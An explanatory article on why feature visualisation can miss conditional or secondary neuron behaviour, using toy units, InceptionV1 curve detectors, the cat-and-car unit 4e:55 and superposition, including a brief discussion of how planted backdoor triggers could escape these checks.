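# Limits of feature visualisation for revealing conditional or secondary neuron behaviour in neural networks

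## What feature visualisation does and how it can miss part of a unit's behaviour

Feature visualisation, sometimes called activation maximisation, is a method for studying what the parts of a neural network respond to. A researcher picks one part, and an optimisation program builds an input, usually an image, that makes this part respond as strongly as possible. The result is one input at which the response is very high. People often read it as a picture of what the part does, so that an image full of dog fur suggests a dog-fur detector. But the same part may also respond to other things, more weakly or only in rare circumstances, and the image may not show them.

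### Units, layers and activations

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which developers set by training on examples rather than by hand. An image classifier is a network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. Many of the classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs commonly used with a list of 1,000 categories.

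Each layer of the network computes new numbers from those produced by the layer before. Early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and later layers to parts of objects and whole objects. A unit is one neuron or, in a convolutional layer, one channel. A convolutional layer applies the same small sets of weights at every position in the image, and a channel is one of these sets applied across all positions. For a given patch of the input, a unit outputs a single number, its activation.

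Every unit in the image classifier InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and applies a function called ReLU (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020, *Zoom In*). ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The weighted sum is called the pre-activation. For example, a unit might have weights 2 and −3 on two earlier units. If those have activations 1 and 0.5, the unit's pre-activation and activation are both 0.5. If the second input rises to 1, the pre-activation falls to −1 and the activation to 0. If it rises to 5, the pre-activation is −13 and the activation is still 0. When the pre-activation is below zero, the activation is therefore the same whether inhibition is mild or very strong, and small changes to the input don't affect it.

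### How the image comes about

Write f(x) for the activation of the chosen unit on input x. The aim is to find the x that makes f(x) largest. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the method, describe the usual procedure. It starts from an image of random noise. The program computes the gradient, which gives for every pixel how much the activation would change if that pixel changed slightly, and moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the activation:

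x(new) = x + ε · ∂f/∂x

where ε is the step size. It repeats this until the activation passes some threshold or a set number of steps runs out. Training a network uses the same machinery, except that training adjusts the weights, while here the weights stay frozen and the image changes. The gradient only describes the immediate neighbourhood of the current image, so the procedure climbs whichever slope it happens to stand on.

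In this bare form, the method produces poor images. When Nguyen and colleagues maximised the "bell pepper" output of a classifier called CaffeNet, the network labelled the resulting image a bell pepper, but it looks like noise to a person. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 adjustable values, and tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in activation without forming any shape. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* that the gradient also favours rapid alternation from pixel to pixel, whereas photographs consist mostly of slow variation. The network's architecture is part of the cause. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) write in *Feature Visualization* that layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, though they do not fully understand the effect.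 The resulting images are closely related to adversarial examples, which are photographs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the network's label.

Researchers therefore regularise, meaning they add constraints that push the result towards something a person can interpret. With a frequency penalty, the program maximises f(x) − R(x), where R(x) might add up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image at every step does much the same, and both methods also discourage genuine edges.

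Random transformations favour patterns such as eyes and curves, which still activate the unit after the image shifts, over noise that depends on exact pixel positions. Before each optimisation step, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert randomly shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again.

A Fourier parameterisation describes the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Gradient ascent then adjusts the waves instead of the pixels, with the waves scaled so that every frequency has equal energy. This does not move the peaks of f, but it can change which peak the ascent reaches. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel et al., 2023) describes a later variant that holds the strength of each wave constant and optimises only its phase, or position.

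The strongest constraint is a learned image prior. In one version, a second network trained on real images turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture, and the program searches over codes. The results look most like photographs, but it is hard to tell which details come from the network under study and which from the generator. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) also raises this drawback.

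### What is gained over real images

A simpler alternative is to run a large set of photographs through the network and select some by how strongly they activate the unit. These photographs, called dataset examples, do not separate what causes the activation from what often appears alongside the cause. If a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, the picture alone does not show whether the bird or the branch caused the response, and if birds in the dataset usually sit on branches, more pictures may not show it either. An optimised image starts from noise, and its contents are there because they raised the activation, so Olah and colleagues treat a visualisation as evidence of a causal link.

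Dataset examples let a researcher examine a unit's whole activation spectrum, from strongly negative through weak to maximal, whereas optimisation generally yields a single extremely positive example and, with some effort, a very negative one. However, researchers commonly inspect only the nine most activating images, which may all belong to one of several types the unit responds to.

A recent study suggests that highly activating images leave out useful information about a feature. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, studied features from sparse autoencoders, which are secondary networks that re-express a layer's activations as many features, few of them active at once. They gave a language model evidence about a feature and asked which of two new images would activate that feature more, so guessing would score 50%. On one set of bird photographs, adding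 images with low activation to the highly activating ones raised accuracy from 66.3% to 73.0%. Accuracy rose in all eight combinations of dataset and network they tried, though by only about two points on ImageNet. The images were real, not synthetic, so the result bears only indirectly on feature visualisation.

### From 2009 to current uses

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced activation maximisation on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. They ran the optimisation from nine random starting images. Most runs ended in roughly the same pattern, and the team was somewhat surprised to conclude that a unit's response seemed to have a single peak. If this were generally true, one picture could describe much of a unit's behaviour, but on patches 20 pixels wide the optimisation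 no longer settled on one pattern.

Later work, including *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), studied convolutional image classifiers. Much of the research after that was on regularisers. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) introduced several that gave clearer images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined the Fourier parameterisation with random transformations and published visualisations of every channel of GoogLeNet.

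Feature visualisation is still used, often as one check among several. Zhu and Cangelosi applied it to a vision transformer, a newer type of network that splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, used it to confirm what a sparse autoencoder feature represented, gradually turning noise into something recognisably like a golf ball. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) does the same for features of a network that processes images of patients' neurons. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses synthetic images to show what the neurons behind a classifier's decision encode. Researchers have also applied the method to models of the brain. For example, *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation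 Maximization* (2025) produces images for small regions of human visual cortex.

Görgün and colleagues generate an image whose internal statistics match those of reference photographs, instead of maximising activation. For a unit inside the network, the references are the patches that activate it most, so this method also doesn't show the unit's weaker responses.

### A toy unit with a weaker second response

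A unit with two inputs is enough to show how a response can drop out of the picture. Let a stand for how much of one pattern a patch contains, say a curve, and b for how much of another, say a green texture. The activation is

f = 10a + 4b

The curve and the green texture compete for the same patch, so their shares, a and b, can add up to at most 1. The activation is 10 for a patch with only the curve, 4 for one with only the green texture, and 7 for an even mixture. Replacing green with curve raises the activation of any mixture, so gradient ascent continues until no green remains and the visualisation shows only the curve. Yet green alone produces 40% of the maximum activation, which may be enough to affect units in the next layer.

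The response to green is a secondary behaviour, meaning a response, often weaker or rarer than the main one, to a second kind of input. Polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, are a well-known source of secondary behaviours. In the toy case, running the ascent again does not reveal the response to green, because f has only one peak and every starting point leads there. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert suggest producing several images at once and rewarding differences between them. This can reveal other facets of a unit, but the reward can also introduce unrelated artefacts.

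### A toy unit with a hidden condition

Now add a third pattern t, say a small yellow square, and let a, b and t each vary freely between 0 and 1. The new activation is

f = 10a + 4b + 24 · ReLU(b + t − 1.5)

The last term is a gate. It stays at zero until b and t together exceed 1.5, so neither can open it alone.

| Input | a | b | t | Gate term | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.8 |
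| Ascent with b held low | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 10.8 |
| Ascent with b free | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 14 |
| Green texture and yellow square only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 16 |
| All three patterns | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 26 |

At the start, b + t − 1.5 equals −1.1. A small increase in t leaves the gate shut, so the gradient with respect to t is exactly zero and the program adds no yellow. If a regulariser that discourages the green texture keeps b at its low starting value, the ascent raises a to 1 and stops at an activation of 10.8. If b is free to rise, it climbs to 1 and the activation reaches 14. The gate is still 0.3 short of opening, so t still has no gradient and the ascent misses the true maximum of 26. The missing behaviour here is stronger than what the picture shows, unlike the green texture in the simpler unit.

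A conditional behaviour is a response or output that appears only when the input meets a particular condition. It can arise in ordinary training, or someone can plant it deliberately so that it stays dormant until a chosen pattern, phrase or context appears. A planted conditional behaviour is called a backdoor, or trojan, and whatever activates it is called the trigger. If an attacker had built the gate into the toy unit, the yellow square would be its trigger.

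With b free, a starting image with t above 0.5 would lead to the full peak, so repeated random starts would soon find it. But a real trigger may be a specific arrangement of many pixels, which random noise seldom comes near. When nine starts lead to the same result, as in the experiments of Erhan and colleagues, this is therefore weak evidence that no gate exists, because all starts below the gate's threshold will lead to the same result.

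Regularisation can make feature visualisation more likely to miss a trigger. Suppose a frequency penalty subtracts 13 from the objective for a full yellow square because of its sharp edges. The penalised objective is then 13 with all three patterns and 14 without the square, so even a perfect search would leave out the square, which is the trigger.

### Missed peaks in real networks

Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, found similar failures in functions barely more complex than the toy unit. One function applies ReLU to each pixel, whose value ranges from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and sums the results. An all-white image maximises it, but pixels that start below zero have no gradient and never change. Another function uses a leaky ReLU, which has a slight slope for negative numbers. In a one-pixel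 version with the paper's settings, a pixel that starts dark ends up black, where the function outputs 0.1, although white would give 0.98.

They also tested ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with a modified gradient that lets some signal through closed ReLUs. After 500 steps, the images reached a mean activation of about 330, compared with 300 using the ordinary gradient. With regularisation, the mean activations were about 130 and 100, respectively. So ordinary gradient ascent stops short of attainable values in a real network. The comparison doesn't show whether the extra activation comes from new content or from more of the same.

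Lucid, the code library that accompanied the 2017 article, offers partial remedies. One of its tutorials maximises a unit's pre-activation, which preserves the gradient even when the unit's own ReLU is closed, but gates in earlier layers remain a problem. The library also lets gradient through closed ReLUs for the first 16 steps, but only where a layer's ordinary gradient is zero throughout. If the toy unit's gate were in the same layer as open units carrying a and b, this fix would never apply.

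### Negative responses and unnatural inputs

Suppose the toy unit also had a term −8c, where c is a pattern that suppresses it. Maximisation drives c to zero, so the finished image looks the same as if the unit ignored c. The activation doesn't reveal the suppression either, because a patch containing only c has a pre-activation of −8, which ReLU turns into 0. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard feature visualisation cannot faithfully explain such units, and proposes minimising the pre-activation as well.

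The optimised input may also be unlike anything the network receives in use. In the example f = 10a + 4b, if a never exceeds 0.3 in real photographs while b often reaches 1, the curve contributes at most 3 and the green texture up to 4. The unit would then mainly detect green on real data, even though its visualisation shows a curve.

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimised images for a network that predicts human brain activity, targeting a region known to respond to faces. All five random starts produced face-like features, consistent with the region's known selectivity, but the predicted response was about 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a photograph of a face. Inputs so far outside the ordinary range may not show how the network behaves within it. An impossibility theorem also sets formal limits on what feature visualisation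 can guarantee.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between optimisation, which tends to produce strongly activating but unnatural images, and searching real images, which is limited by what the dataset contains. The limit on searching is severe for backdoors, because an attacker will normally choose a trigger that ordinary photographs do not include, and dataset examples will not reveal such a trigger.

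## Curve detector 3b:379: testing a unit for a rare second function

Unit 3b:379 in InceptionV1 is channel 379 of an early layer called mixed3b. It responds to curves in one orientation, and nine other units in that layer respond to curves in other orientations. In 2020, Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI spent months studying these ten units. Their study remains the most thorough published attempt to show that a unit has no meaningful secondary behaviour.

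The team made four claims. The first, causality, is that curves themselves activate the unit, rather than something that tends to accompany curves in photographs. The second, generality, is that the unit responds to many sorts of curve, across a wide range of radii and regardless of brightness, colour or texture. The third, purity, is that the unit has no meaningful second function. The fourth is that the ten units in the family together cover all orientations. Purity is the hardest to establish, because the evidence for it consists of searches that found no second function.

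Feature visualisation supports the causality claim directly. Every run produced curves, even with a diversity term that rewarded differences between images. The team took this as strong evidence that the unit does not respond about equally to different kinds of thing. But they accepted that a unit could behave quite differently at lower activations, or respond weakly to a second class of images. The visualisations also contain short lines perpendicular to the curve, which seem to excite the unit slightly. The team considered several explanations but did not settle on one.

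### Photographs from the whole activation spectrum

The team next measured how the unit responds to patches of ImageNet photographs. Its pre-activation averages about −200 and is above zero for about 11% of patches. Within that 11%, the number of patches falls exponentially as activation rises, so strong responses are very rare.

They then sampled images from every part of this range instead of only the most activating ones. The strongest activations came from curves resembling the visualisation, and weak ones from imperfect curves that were too flat or slightly off-angle. Pre-activations near zero mostly came from straight lines or images without arcs. The most negative pre-activations came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. The unit therefore looked as if it was responding weakly to poorer versions of its preferred curve, as one would expect if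 it had a single function.

To test this impression, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand as curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves or unrelated images, without seeing their activations. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each 100-unit band of activation. The four groups separated cleanly by activation, but many images that activated the unit were in the unrelated group.

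How much these images matter depends on how they are weighted. If every case counts equally, the far more numerous weak responses almost entirely obscure the strong responses to curves. The team preferred to weight each case by its activation, so an activation a with probability p(a) contributes a · p(a) to the unit's average output. In an exponential distribution, activations above three times the mean make up only 5% of the positive cases but about 20% of the total activation. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's output.

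The remaining 45% is large enough that it could include a second function. The team put it down to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire, and tested part of this explanation with attribution, a method that shows which earlier units caused a given activation. The photographs alone might suggest a clock detector, for example, because many of the most activating ones show clocks. The pre-activation is a weighted sum, so each earlier unit's contribution is its activation times its weight. For single photographs, the team calculated these contributions and synthesised a picture showing what the most influential earlier units respond to.

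In many of the supposedly unrelated images, these pictures revealed faint curves that the labelling had missed. Cammarata had found such curves hard to judge by eye, because looking at hundreds of curves had started to cause afterimages. Attribution therefore reclassifies some of the 45% as curves, though it is unclear how much. It could also miss hidden secondary behaviour in earlier units, because the pictures are feature visualisations of those units and would still show their main behaviour.

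### Drawn curves and angles

Clear curves are uncommon in photographs, so the team also drew their own and varied the orientation and curvature systematically. Neuroscientists use similar synthetic stimuli to study cells in the visual system. Some simple drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Tighter curves activated the unit over a wider range of orientations, which makes sense because a tighter curve contains more orientations, and a full circle contains all of them.

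A unit that responds to curves might also respond to any shape with edges in a matching orientation. To check, the team drew pairs of straight lines meeting at a corner. The unit responded weakly when one line matched the direction of its preferred curve, and more strongly when the whole corner resembled that curve. The strongest response rose with each step as they gradually rounded the corner. The team regards the weaker responses as a by-product of how the network detects curves rather than a second function.

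A tuning curve plots a unit's activation against a property of the stimulus, here its orientation. When the team rotated photographs that activated one unit, that unit's response gradually faded while the response of the unit for the next orientation rose. Tuning curves also revealed secondary responses in other layers. In two earlier layers, curve detectors also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, responses the team calls echoes. The units in mixed3b have no echoes. In the next layer, unit 4a:406 looked like a curve detector with puzzling extra responses at two other angles, but photographs showed that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Because the methods could find secondary responses of this kind, the failure to find one in 3b:379 is some evidence that it has none.

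The drawings also showed that the unit is fragile, since barely perceptible changes in orientation or curvature could shift its activation by several standard deviations. The team suspected that changes to individual pixels could disrupt it even more. The claim that the unit is pure is therefore best limited to ordinary photographs and simple drawings.

### Evidence from the weights

*Zoom In* (Olah et al.) gives seven arguments that these units detect curves. Four rest on the unit's responses: feature visualisation, dataset examples, synthetic stimuli and the joint tuning of the ten units. The other three rest on circuits, which are connected sets of units and the weights between them. Weights are particularly relevant to rare behaviour because a researcher can inspect them without first finding an input that causes the behaviour.

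The fifth argument concerns how the network builds the unit. A 5 by 5 grid of weights links each earlier curve unit to a full curve detector. When the two prefer similar orientations, the positive weights in this grid trace out a curve, so the detector adds up evidence for short pieces of curve at each point along its preferred shape. Earlier units that prefer the opposite orientation have negative weights and suppress the detector.

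Olah and colleagues saw nothing in the weights that suggested a second cause of firing, but they did not understand the role of many smaller weights, which can add up. If an unusual pattern gave 200 earlier units an activation of 1 each, and each had a weight of 0.05, together they would contribute as much as one such unit with a weight of 10. The grids also simplify the computation by merging two successive steps into one and ignoring the ReLU between them. The omission matters because a ReLU hid the condition in the toy unit with a gate.

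The sixth argument is based on how later units use the curve detectors' output. The units that rely on it respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, and they use the curve signal as expected. If 3b:379 also carried useful information about, say, fur, we would expect some fur detectors to use it. This is good evidence against a second function that the network relies on, but weaker evidence against an accidental response that no later unit relies on.

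For the seventh argument, the researchers rebuilt the curve detectors by hand. In a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, leading up to curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared these artificial units with the natural ones on synthetic curves and found similar responses across a range of radii and orientations. This shows that the team's account of the algorithm is sufficient to detect curves. But two units can respond alike to every curve and still differ on other images, so the match is weak evidence of purity. The artificial units also cope less well with colours and textures, so the natural weights do something the hand-written ones leave out.

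Olah and colleagues concede that their arguments "don't fully exclude the possibility of some rare secondary case". They conclude that any other stimulus that activates the units must be rare or activate them more weakly.

### What sampling can rule out

If a fraction p of all images contains a second kind of stimulus, the chance that none of n randomly drawn images contains it is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million images.

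| How often the stimulus occurs | Chance of at least one in 800 images | Chance of at least one in 1.28 million images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 55% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.8% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.08% | 72% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.008% | 12% |
| Never in this kind of data | 0 | 0 |

If someone searched all 1.28 million images without finding the stimulus, and would certainly have noticed it, they could say with 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than about one image in 430,000. That limit would still allow more than 2,000 cases in a billion images.

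People look at hundreds of images, not a million. Cammarata's sample was more informative than 800 random images would have been, because it drew equally on rare strong activations and common weak ones. How much this helps depends on how strongly the second stimulus activates the unit.

Sampling patches by activation is likely to find a rare stimulus that activates the unit strongly, but likely to miss one that activates it weakly. For example, a stimulus might occur in one patch in a million, and a researcher might label 50 patches from each activation band. If the stimulus activates the unit strongly, it might fall in a band that holds only one patch in 100,000. It would make up 10% of that band, and the 50 labelled patches would have a 99.5% chance of including it. If it activates the unit weakly, it might fall in a band that holds 5% of all patches. It would then make up only one in 50,000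 patches in the band, and the chance would drop to 0.1%.

Neither kind of sampling can detect an attacker's trigger that is absent from ordinary photographs, because p is then zero. The formula also assumes that the images a network receives in use resemble those in the sample, and an attacker can make that assumption false. As far as anyone knows, nobody had planted a trigger in InceptionV1, so the practical concern with 3b:379 is an accidental second response. But the same tests could give equally reassuring results for a unit with a planted trigger.

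### Do weak activations matter?

Experiments on other classifiers suggest that weak activations collectively affect the network's output, so a weak second response may not be harmless. Some weak activations may still have no effect, for instance where a network uses max pooling, which passes only the largest activation in each neighbourhood to the next layer.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set the units of ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and measured how the network's accuracy and error changed on each ImageNet validation image. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a unit most accounted for 1.5% of its total impact, and the top 10% for 31%. The top 10% accounted for 39% in the last group of layers but 12% in the first convolutional layer, barely above the 10% expected if every image mattered equally. If InceptionV1 is similar, the weaker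 responses of an early unit such as 3b:379 have a large combined effect.

These figures probably overstate the case somewhat. Oikarinen and Weng ranked images by a unit's average activation across all positions, so an image with one small, strongly activating patch could rank low. They also added up the sizes of the changes regardless of direction, so small random effects count towards the total.

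A separate question is whether a unit's weak responses mean something different from its strong ones. In the same network, Oikarinen and Weng found a unit in a late layer that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco studied this more systematically in the last layer of ResNet18 in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023). They split each unit's positive activations into five bands and searched for the combination of labelled concepts that best matched each band.

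In the lowest activation band, 93% of the 128 units that La Rosa and colleagues examined matched only generic descriptions such as "black or blue or grey". Untrained networks gave similar results, so these activations probably carry little specific meaning. The share fell to 37% in the second band and to almost nothing above it. Across all bands, about 85% of units responded to unrelated concepts, compared with 31% in an earlier study of the highest activations alone. One unit's bands matched windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues caution that judging whether concepts are related is subjective. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models, where different concepts tend to occupy different parts of a unit's activation range.

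On this evidence, second functions are most likely to show up at intermediate activations, which researchers miss if they look only at the top images. Cammarata's sample for 3b:379 included images from that range, and most of them showed imperfect curves. This is better evidence than the visualisation alone that the unit has only one function.

### What later work found among the curve detectors

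The combined tuning curves of the ten units have two large gaps in orientation, which the original team explained partly by "double curve" units that respond to curves in two orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) re-examined these gaps with sparse autoencoders. Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve units, and others filled gaps where no single unit responded. A network can represent such a feature through a combination of units, so studying units one by one can miss it.

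Gorton also examined 3b:359, one of the double curve units. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, two for single curves and one for the double curve. Under a stronger sparsity penalty, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features strengthened, which suggests that the double-curve feature was an artefact of the method. The unit seemed to have one odd preference, but it probably contributes to two separate curve features.

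Gorton did not report a second function for 3b:379. But the main analysis covered only one branch of the layer, a group of units that share a filter size. A later experiment across all branches found that even the features most concentrated in that branch had only about 80% of their positive weight there. The main analysis may therefore have missed some features. Gorton also trained the autoencoders on ImageNet photographs, so they are no better than earlier methods at finding responses to things those photographs lack.

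*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) supports the family claim with a second method. Gorton trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder on activations from rotated and mirrored versions of each image, and it sorted the features of mixed3b into families without manual labelling. Curve features matched themselves only after a full 360-degree turn, while a line feature did so after 180 degrees.

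Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that both the units and the autoencoder features are fragments of one continuous structure. Their method looks for groups of directions in a layer's activations instead of single directions. One such group stayed active for curves of every orientation, and the activations traced a closed loop as the curve turned. They broke the loop down into waves that repeat every 360, 180 and 120 degrees, which account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation respectively.

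The second wave may explain echoes. Let θ be the angle between a curve and a unit's preferred orientation, and suppose the unit's pre-activation is cos θ + 1.5 cos 2θ. This is 2.5 at the preferred orientation, −1.5 at 90 degrees and 0.5 at 180 degrees, so the unit also responds weakly to the opposite curve. If the factor of 1.5 falls to 0.5, the value at 180 degrees becomes −0.5, and ReLU removes the echo. Fel and colleagues also use this second wave to explain why some curve units' responses repeat every 180 degrees. On their account, an echo is part of how the network represents orientation, and a unit's tuning depends on how it combines the waves.

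## Unit 4e:55: one unit that responds to cats and to cars

Unit 4e:55 is channel 55 of mixed4e, an InceptionV1 layer that comes after the one with the curve detectors. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and is an often-cited example of a polysemantic unit.

Olah and colleagues distinguish polysemantic units from units that respond to several facets of one thing. For example, another InceptionV1 unit responds to dog heads facing either left or right. Someone who has seen one facet of that unit could guess the other, but someone who has seen only a cat's face for 4e:55 would have no reason to guess that it also responds to cars.

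### Do cats and cars share a visual property?

Olah and colleagues reject the explanation that 4e:55 has a single function, detecting something that a cat's face and the front of a car might share, such as two bright round spots side by side. They point out that the optimised images contain the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts. If the unit only needed two round spots, adding whiskers and fur would not raise its activation.

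This argument is reasonable, but it relies on judging pictures by eye, and a shared property can be hard to spot. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) describes a unit in the classifier ResNet-50 that responds to toy windmills and dog ears. An automatic measure of image similarity separated the dogs from the windmills, yet the unit seems to detect triangular shapes, which both contain.

The network's circuits also make it less likely that 4e:55 responds to a property shared by cats and cars, although this evidence comes from other units. Layer mixed4c contains a unit that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The network then spreads the car signal over several units in the next layer that mainly detect dogs, rather than creating another pure car unit there. It therefore separates cars from animals before mixing them again.

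A more direct test is to paste patches into images. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, sorted the 50 patches that most activated each ResNet-50 unit into groups. Inserting a patch that matched one of a unit's groups raised the unit's activation more than inserting a random or non-matching patch did. This test can confirm that both cats and cars activate a unit, but not that cats and cars have nothing in common.

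### Rewarding differences between images

The visualisations of 4e:55 in *Feature Visualization* show cats, foxes and cars. To produce them, the program optimised several images together and added a diversity term to the objective. For each image, it computes a Gram matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active in the same places:

G(i, j) = Σ over all positions (x, y) of layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j]

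Here layer[x, y, i] is the activation of channel i at position (x, y). If channel i responds to fur and channel j to whiskers, G(i, j) is large when fur and whiskers occur together, wherever they are in the image. The diversity term then compares the matrices of every pair of images a and b:

C = − Σ over a, Σ over b ≠ a of [vec(G_a) · vec(G_b)] / [‖vec(G_a)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖]

The symbol vec means writing the matrix out as one long list. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they do not overlap. The minus sign makes C higher when the images differ.

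Adding a diversity term can correct a misleading first impression of a unit. Ordinary optimisation suggested that unit 143 of layer mixed4a detects the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit mostly detects fur texture. Photographs, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture, broadly confirmed this.

Whether a weak response appears depends on the weight of the diversity term. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 for cats and 4 for cars, and the program makes two images. If both show cats, adding an unrelated pattern to one lowers the unit's activation for that image to 9 but halves its similarity to the other. The table shows the total objective, assuming the cat and car images have a similarity of zero. The sum counts each pair of images twice, once in each order.

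| Pair of images | Weight 0.5 | Weight 4 | Weight 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical cats | 19 | 12 | 8 |
| A cat, and a cat with an unrelated pattern | 18.5 | 15 | 13 |
| A cat and a car | 14 | 14 | 14 |

When the diversity term has a low weight, the best result is two cats. At a medium weight the best result includes an artefact, and it includes the car only at a high weight. Someone who didn't already know about the car could not tell which weight to trust. The term also doesn't specifically favour a hidden trigger, because it rewards any difference equally.

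### Starting from different photographs

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, changed the starting image instead of the objective. For a unit that represents one of ImageNet's categories, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the category's roughly 1,300 training photographs through the network and record the 4,096 activations of a late layer for each.
2. Compress each list of activations to 50 numbers, and then to two, so that similar photographs lie close together on a map.
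3. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means, a method that assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest each centre into one blurry image.
5. Run activation maximisation from each blurry image instead of from noise.

For the "grocery store" unit, this produced rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier and the front of a shop. Ordinary visualisation would tend to mix fragments of these. The network classified one of the images as "custard apple" and another as "fig", with "grocery store" as the second-ranked label for both.

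For units inside the network, the team started with the 1,000 photographs, out of 50,000 in the validation set, that activated the unit most. The procedure therefore misses weaker responses and anything absent from the photographs. A rare facet can also disappear in the averaging. If only five of the 1,000 photographs show cars, k-means may put them in a cluster of something else, and they may not be among the 15 nearest its centre.

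Starting from an image that shows a facet does not guarantee that the final image will show it, because the ascent can move away from that facet. In the first toy unit, f = 10a + 4b, an image that starts with only green texture still ends with only a curve. *Feature Visualization* describes the method's success as limited.

### Superposition: more features than units

A widely accepted explanation for polysemantic units is superposition. The idea is that a network stores more features than it has units by representing each feature as a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations across several units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in small networks that compress a list of features x into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it:

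x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature, Wᵀ reads the features back out, and b is a set of constants that can suppress small errors.

For example, two units can store three features if a cat produces activations of (1, 0), a dog (0, 1) and a car (0.6, 0.8), and every constant in b is −0.8. The readouts are then ReLU(unit 1 − 0.8) for the cat, ReLU(unit 2 − 0.8) for the dog and ReLU(0.6 × unit 1 + 0.8 × unit 2 − 0.8) for the car.

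| Patch contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat readout | Dog readout | Car readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Car | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Cat and dog | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

When only one feature is present, the readouts identify it correctly. Yet unit 1 responds to cats and, more weakly, to cars. Its visualisation might show only a cat, even though later layers depend on its response to cars.

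The features can interfere with each other. A cat and a dog together produce a false car signal three times as strong as that of a real car. This matters little if the features are rare. If cats and dogs each appear independently in 1% of patches, both appear in only one patch in 10,000.

Elhage and colleagues found that sparsity, meaning how rarely features are present, determined whether superposition occurred. They trained networks to store five features in two dimensions. When features were often present, the networks stored the two most important and dropped the rest. The networks stored four features when each was absent 80% of the time, and all five when each was absent 90% of the time. The networks were tiny and the data artificial, so it is unclear how closely large classifiers follow the same pattern.

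Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic units. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites earlier work in which they arose from noise, or from a training penalty that favours sparse activations, rather than from a shortage of units.

### Sorting the images that activate a unit

One way to separate a unit's functions is to cluster the dataset images that activate it most. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) did this in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* for units in a late layer of Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1. For each unit, they took the top 100 images, grouped them by the whole layer's activations, and averaged the activations within each group to get one direction per group.

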